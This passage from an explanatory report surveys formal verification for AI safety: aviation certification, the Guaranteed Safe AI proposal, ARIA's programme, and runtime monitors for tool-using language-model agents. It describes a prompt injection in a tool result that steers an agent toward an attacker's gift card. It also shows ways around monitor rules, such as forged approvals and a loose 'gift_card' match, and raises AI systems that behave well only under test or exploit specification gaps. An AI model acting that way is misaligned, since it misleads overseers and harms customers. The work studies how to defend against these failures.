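Aviation regulators have done the most to work out how learned components could fit into certification. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper containing the second issue of its machine learning guidance, which covers applications that assist people or work alongside them. As Dario and colleagues report, EASA defines an operational design domain as the conditions a component is designed to work in, including the weather, place and time of day. EASA also recommends training data that represent this domain, and stresses the need to detect inputs unlike that data. For a proof, defining the domain corresponds to stating which inputs the proof covers, and detecting unfamiliar inputs corresponds to monitoring whether inputs are covered.

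EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, an April 2023 study with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, looked at where formal methods could help. Its practical example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of equipment. According to EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome*, the study identified formal methods as an efficient way to meet certification objectives. A proof is therefore a possible form of evidence, not a requirement. A later EASA project, whose test cases included drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu, examined whether data are representative, how well a model generalises and how robust it is. EASA plans to use the findings in writing its rules.

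American agencies are at a similar stage. NASA (2024) listed the kinds of evidence that a learned aircraft component would need. The final report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify such components with confidence. Paul, Prince and colleagues, in work for the Federal Aviation Administration, tried an approach called Overarching Properties on a system that lines an aircraft up with the runway. The approach separates the question of whether the defined behaviour is what people want from the question of whether the implementation meets the definition. Smith drew a similar distinction in 1985. A proof helps mainly with the second question.

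The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been developing a joint process standard since 2019, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025, and SAE International (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. According to The Air Current, the first version will cover only frozen models trained by supervised learning, that is, on examples with known answers. Frozen weights suit formal verification, but the restriction to supervised learning would exclude controllers like those of the racing car. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

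## Applying the method to general-purpose AI

Engineers can list the quantities that matter for a network that only controls braking. They can't do this for general-purpose AI, because the same language model may translate code, answer medical questions and make payments. It often works as an agent, acting through software tools. Some researchers want to model the effects of such a system on the world and prove that those effects are acceptable. Others only check each action against written rules.

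### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that a powerful AI system should act only after a verifier has certified that the system, or its output, meets a safety specification in a world model. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. Nobody needs to understand the AI system itself. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it.

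In the formal definition, the world model returns a set of probability distributions for each state and action, rather than a single distribution. The specification assigns a score ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nothing goes wrong, to a policy π (the rule by which the system chooses actions) and a model m. The verifier calculates or bounds this score, and the system passes if the result is in a range that people have declared acceptable.

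Suppose a power grid controller's plan involves switching off a line ten times. Engineers don't know the exact chance of an overload each time, but they are sure it is between 0.1% and 0.5%, whatever happened before. The verifier has to assume 0.5%, which means the chance of at least one overload is at most 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%. If the specification allows only 2%, the verifier rejects the plan, even though the true figure may be only 1%.

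Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The three scales are separate, so entries in the same row don't belong together.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Plain language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
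| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomised tests of stated properties |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physics | Logic, with networks that recognise human concepts | Automated search for failures from outside |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts, all audited by people | The same search, using internal states |
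| 6 | | Hand-written and comprehensive | A search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a bound on what is still uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof people can read |

Only verifiers at level 8 or above give what the paper calls strong guarantees. The braking proof has a level 3 specification and a level 9 verifier. The paper puts hand-written world models at level 4 or 5, which seems too high for the one in the braking proof. Level 3 fits better because nobody derived the limits on the car's brakes from the laws of physics.

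The paper also proposes several ways to handle errors in the world model. The model can allow a set of human behaviours without assigning them probabilities, which is the over-approximation used throughout verification. It can include many competing theories, weighted by how well they fit the data. A monitor can watch for observations that contradict the model and hand control to a simpler backup system. The AI system can also be allowed to act for a limited time, after which someone has to verify it again.

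A footnote shows why the time limit matters. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1%, this bound is 90% after 100 steps, 37% after 1,000 and almost zero after 10,000. An agent that takes one step a second reaches 1,000 steps in about 17 minutes. The actual probability of safety may be higher, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. But by the earlier calculation, it takes about 3,000 tests without an error to rule out an error rate above 0.1%.

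### Whether anyone can model biology or society

The paper's examples vary greatly in difficulty. In one, an AI translates a program from C to Rust, and the specification requires the two versions to behave identically and the Rust version to lack certain security flaws. In another, an AI diagnoses diseases, and the world model includes "a model of the human body", which nobody has. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, which was near the limit of what was then possible. Critics argue that the most serious threats from AI involve bodies, minds and societies, so proofs about them need models and measurements that are far out of reach.

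Much of the argument has been about machines that make DNA. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who later worked on the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, proposed in 2023 that such machines should carry safety proofs. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds takes this to mean proving that a sequence is safe for humans, and says it would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Defenders reply that the machine only has to refuse sequences that aren't on an approved list L. The specification is then

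if the machine makes x, then x is in L.

Engineers can prove, without knowing any biology, that a DNA synthesizer's software will never make a sequence that its list rules out. The proof covers every request, including those from a very capable AI. Biologists still have to decide what belongs on the list, and the proof doesn't cover someone who later joins two approved fragments or tampers with the machine.

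This reply works for the list, but Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an AI that verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. That requires a model of biology, though a conservative one might be enough, such as one that rejects every sequence coding for a protein that could help a virus enter a human cell. This model would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it would miss a toxin that doesn't need a virus. Someone would still have to prove limits on how the proteins interact.

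Conservative models of people have the same problem as conservative models of drivers. If a formal model includes every possible use of a chatbot's answer, hardly any answer counts as safe. Some defenders of the method accept that chatbots are unsuitable for it and suggest applying it to power grids and supply chains instead.

### Whether the problem has only moved

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a world model only replaces the original problem with that of showing that the model matches reality. In the talk, Hatfield-Dodds argues that the time would be better spent directly on listing what could go wrong and why. The objection is close to Smith's 1985 point that there was no theory of how models relate to the world.

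Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that writing those beliefs down in a world model at least lets outsiders challenge them. They add that if no model is accurate enough to show that a system is safe, then presumably nothing can.

The first part of the answer is right. Moving a problem can be progress, as it was for the braking car, because its braking error is easier to measure than its risk of crashing. The second part goes too far. Doctors prescribe drugs that have passed large trials, even though nobody can model the body well enough to prove them safe. The trials provide statistical evidence about patients like those who took part.

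Unlike a drug, a capable AI system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, as the paper also discusses. That is a good reason to want an argument that doesn't rest on tests alone, but it doesn't show that anyone can build the formal model such an argument needs.

The paper also argues that an AI made dangerous by its ability to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. But an attacker only has to predict the results of one plan, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might choose. The AI's model may also be encoded in weights that nobody can interpret. The paper accepts that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when modelling people.

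Hatfield-Dodds also objects that networks with billions of weights are far too large for verifiers. This is true, but it mostly doesn't apply to the proposal, which verifies the network's outputs rather than the network itself. Size would become a problem again if the specification relied on a large network to recognise harm, as a level 4 specification might.

### Whether narrow systems are enough

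Defenders point out that engineers design systems that are simple enough to analyse, such as chips that follow strict layout rules, and rarely prove things about the world as they find it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with a machine that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or AI hardware that works only in a permitted place.

Hatfield-Dodds supports verified software but doubts that it can replace general-purpose AI, because machine learning will remain better at some tasks. Restricting AI to answering questions is also unstable, since a user can automate a loop that asks for the best next action, carries it out and asks again. Even a perfect gate protects only those who use it, and the paper acknowledges that technical solutions aren't sufficient unless people adopt them everywhere.

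Critics also ask why a system with a guarantee would need runtime monitors. It would need them because the guarantee, like the braking proof, holds only if the model is right, a condition that the name "Guaranteed Safe AI" makes easy to forget.

Several of these disagreements are empirical:

| Disagreement | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| Whether a conservative model of biology can be useful | Its verdicts on known sequences that nobody used to build it: a single dangerous one accepted refutes it, and too many harmless ones rejected make it useless |
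| How much valuable work can go through a gate | The share of real tasks for which a team can write a specification that rejects deliberately bad solutions |
| Whether developers would accept a gate | The cost, delay and lost ability compared with the same AI system without one |
| Whether verified systems withstand attack | Attempts to break them, sorted by the assumption that each successful attack exploited |

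How much risk is acceptable is not an empirical question. Dalrymple and colleagues say that society should ideally decide it by collective deliberation.

### What ARIA has funded

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme based on these ideas, which Dalrymple led at first. In a call for proposals, ARIA (2025) described the aim as building "gatekeeper" AI that identifies and reduces the risks of other AI agents. ARIA has since dropped that part of the programme, cancelling an £18 million competition to develop the machine learning for it before choosing a team. Dalrymple explains the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Frontier models had improved faster than expected, and Dalrymple thought they would soon gain many of the necessary abilities anyway.

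Nora Ammann, who has since taken over as director, gives a second reason for the change of direction. She writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, that international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient. According to the agency's web page for the programme, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, events have also disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This supports the critics' doubts about adoption but gives little evidence of whether a gatekeeper would work, since nobody received the money to build one.

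ARIA's programme runs until the end of 2027 and now has two parts. The first is an open-source toolkit that large groups of AI agents could use to write models, specifications and proofs. The programme's mathematicians are working on a common language for systems that mix software, physics, chance and neural networks. The second part applies such methods to cybersecurity, where ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million. In an earlier project on drug supply chains, researchers interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their processes.

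The method suits cybersecurity because a program is already precisely defined, so its model can be far more accurate than any model of a body or a society.

### Rules for agents that use tools

Most of the recent formal work on language-model agents uses a much smaller model than Dalrymple and colleagues had in mind. It treats the agent as a sequence of tool calls, such as "look up order 12" or "pay £30 to this account". Let h be the history so far, with the arguments and results of every call, and let P be the set of permitted histories. A monitor intercepts each proposed call a and lets it through only if

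h followed by a is in P.

The empty history breaks no rules, and the monitor blocks any call that would turn a permitted history into a forbidden one. The agent therefore can't produce a forbidden history, however long it runs. This holds whatever the language model does, even if the model is faulty or an attacker controls it.

For example, a shop might allow a payment only if the customer has approved that exact payment and the agent hasn't used the approval yet. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe how such a rule works:

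1. A customer wants to exchange an item, and an attacker has hidden an instruction in the text that one of the agent's tools returns.
2. The agent follows the instruction and tries to charge the price difference to the attacker's choice of gift card.
3. The monitor refuses, because the log contains no approval and the card isn't on the customer's account.
4. The agent asks the customer, who confirms the exchange on a trusted screen.
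5. The agent repeats the call with the approved details. The monitor allows it and marks the approval as used, so a second attempt would fail.

The rules are written in Lean, the proof language behind TorchLean. Sankar and colleagues proved that every call the monitor allows satisfies the logical meaning of the rules. If any necessary data are missing, the monitor blocks the call.

In tests with five language models on customer-service tasks, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the monitor and none with it. The theorem guarantees that there will be none, provided that the monitor sees every call and receives correct data. When the monitor explained its refusals, the agents completed 70.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% without the monitor, a small difference that could be due to chance.

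A second benchmark included deliberate attacks. The monitor cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The agents had no permission to change any records in this test, so many legitimate tasks were impossible. Some attacks do their harm through the text of a reply, which the monitor doesn't check. In customer service and travel, these attacks still succeeded 30.2% of the time, compared with 41.0% without the monitor.

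### What the list of calls leaves out

The theorem guarantees that an unused approval is on record before the payment, but not that the approval was informed. The proof doesn't cover how a conversation is turned into an approval record. In the experiments, a separate language model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded approvals incorrectly.

A customer can also genuinely click to approve a charge without knowing about it. Suppose the agent tells the customer that the new item costs the same, the screen shows a £30 charge in small print, and the customer confirms without reading it. The log then contains a valid approval for exactly that charge. The shop can require the screen to display the price prominently and record that it did, but no log entry shows that the customer understood it.

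*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that rules about an agent's history depend on trustworthy information about where data came from. For example, if an email that reads "the customer has approved this" can create an approval record, an agent can satisfy a rule requiring approval even if the customer never gave it.

A tool call is also different from its effect. *Soteria* (2026), which checks an agent's plan before it runs and then monitors the calls, gives the example of a payment tool specified to return a confirmation number. The number doesn't prove that the money arrived. *TrustBound* (2026) describes a business that pauses its agent after a $200 hotel payment receives no reply. The agent makes no more calls, but the payment may still go through minutes later.

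Even a perfectly enforced formula can differ from the rule people wanted. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shop policy that refunds must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The paper's formula accepts a payment method if it matches the original or if its name contains "gift_card", so a refund could go to a thief's gift card unless another rule or the payment system rejects it. The paper calls the formula a faithful translation. It reports that its agents followed the rules 100% of the time, compared with 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the method, but a perfect score for obeying this formula would not reveal the difference between the formula and the policy.

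Fixed rules work for a shop, but a personal assistant needs different rules for each request. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write these rules from the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have planted. If the user asks for a refund to "the person who sent me money last week", the agent must first list the transactions. It may then pay only a sender and an amount from that list. If Ann sent £20 and Ben sent £500, this rule, read literally, would let the agent send £500 to Ann. A tighter rule would tie each amount to its sender.

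Tiffany and colleagues measured how much harm such rules permit. They assumed that an attacker fully controls the agent, then checked whether any permitted sequence of actions achieves the attack. The rules excluded 93–95% of attacks on one benchmark and 62–85% on another with longer tasks. The remaining attacks would succeed even with flawless enforcement, because the rules allow them. A vague request produces loose rules, and the system doesn't check whether the request is harmful.

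A monitor that works by blocking an agent's tool calls can stop an unapproved payment, but it can't make the agent take a required action, such as sending a refund it has promised. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) criticises an earlier system because its rules can require that something has already happened, but not that a follow-up action will happen. The paper's own contracts state separately what the agent must do and what it may assume about its surroundings. *CaMeLoT* (2026) instead checks in advance that a whole plan meets the user's requirements, including things that must eventually happen.

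### When proofs become cheap

Proofs used to take so much work that few teams attempted them. ARIA's call for cybersecurity projects, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), gives the example of seL4, the verified core of an operating system. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or roughly 1.4 lines per person per working day. AI is quickly reducing this work. On a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, standard language models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

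When proofs take little effort to produce, it becomes practical to verify far more software, and to verify it again after every update. Teams can also extend a proof from the source code to the machine instructions and eventually the chip, which narrows the implementation gap. In a gate of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues propose, the verifier could become the easiest part.

When proofs take little time, most of the remaining work is in the specification and the assumptions. Suppose a project needs 50 weeks for the proof and 10 weeks to write and check the specification. If the proof took no time, the project would still take 10 weeks, all spent on the specification. Ammann similarly argues that as proofs scale up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people have to audit these carefully.

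Weak specifications may also do more damage when an AI writes the program. A human programmer who knows what a program is for often fills gaps in the specification sensibly, but an AI that only has to satisfy the verifier can exploit them.

However, proofs that take little effort to produce can help find such weaknesses. A team can list consequences that should follow from its rules and ask an AI to prove or refute each one, though this only tests the consequences someone thinks to list. For the shop, one consequence is that no refund ever goes to a gift card outside the customer's account. The formula that only looks for "gift_card" in the name doesn't imply this, and a counterexample would show why.

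ARIA therefore plans to have independent attackers test the verified systems. In each eight-week cycle, the builders spend six weeks writing and proving a system, the attackers spend a week trying to break it, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. According to the call, a specification may be incomplete and the assumptions may fail in use. The call leaves out phishing, badly configured systems and compromised suppliers. By its estimate, the attacks it does address account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.
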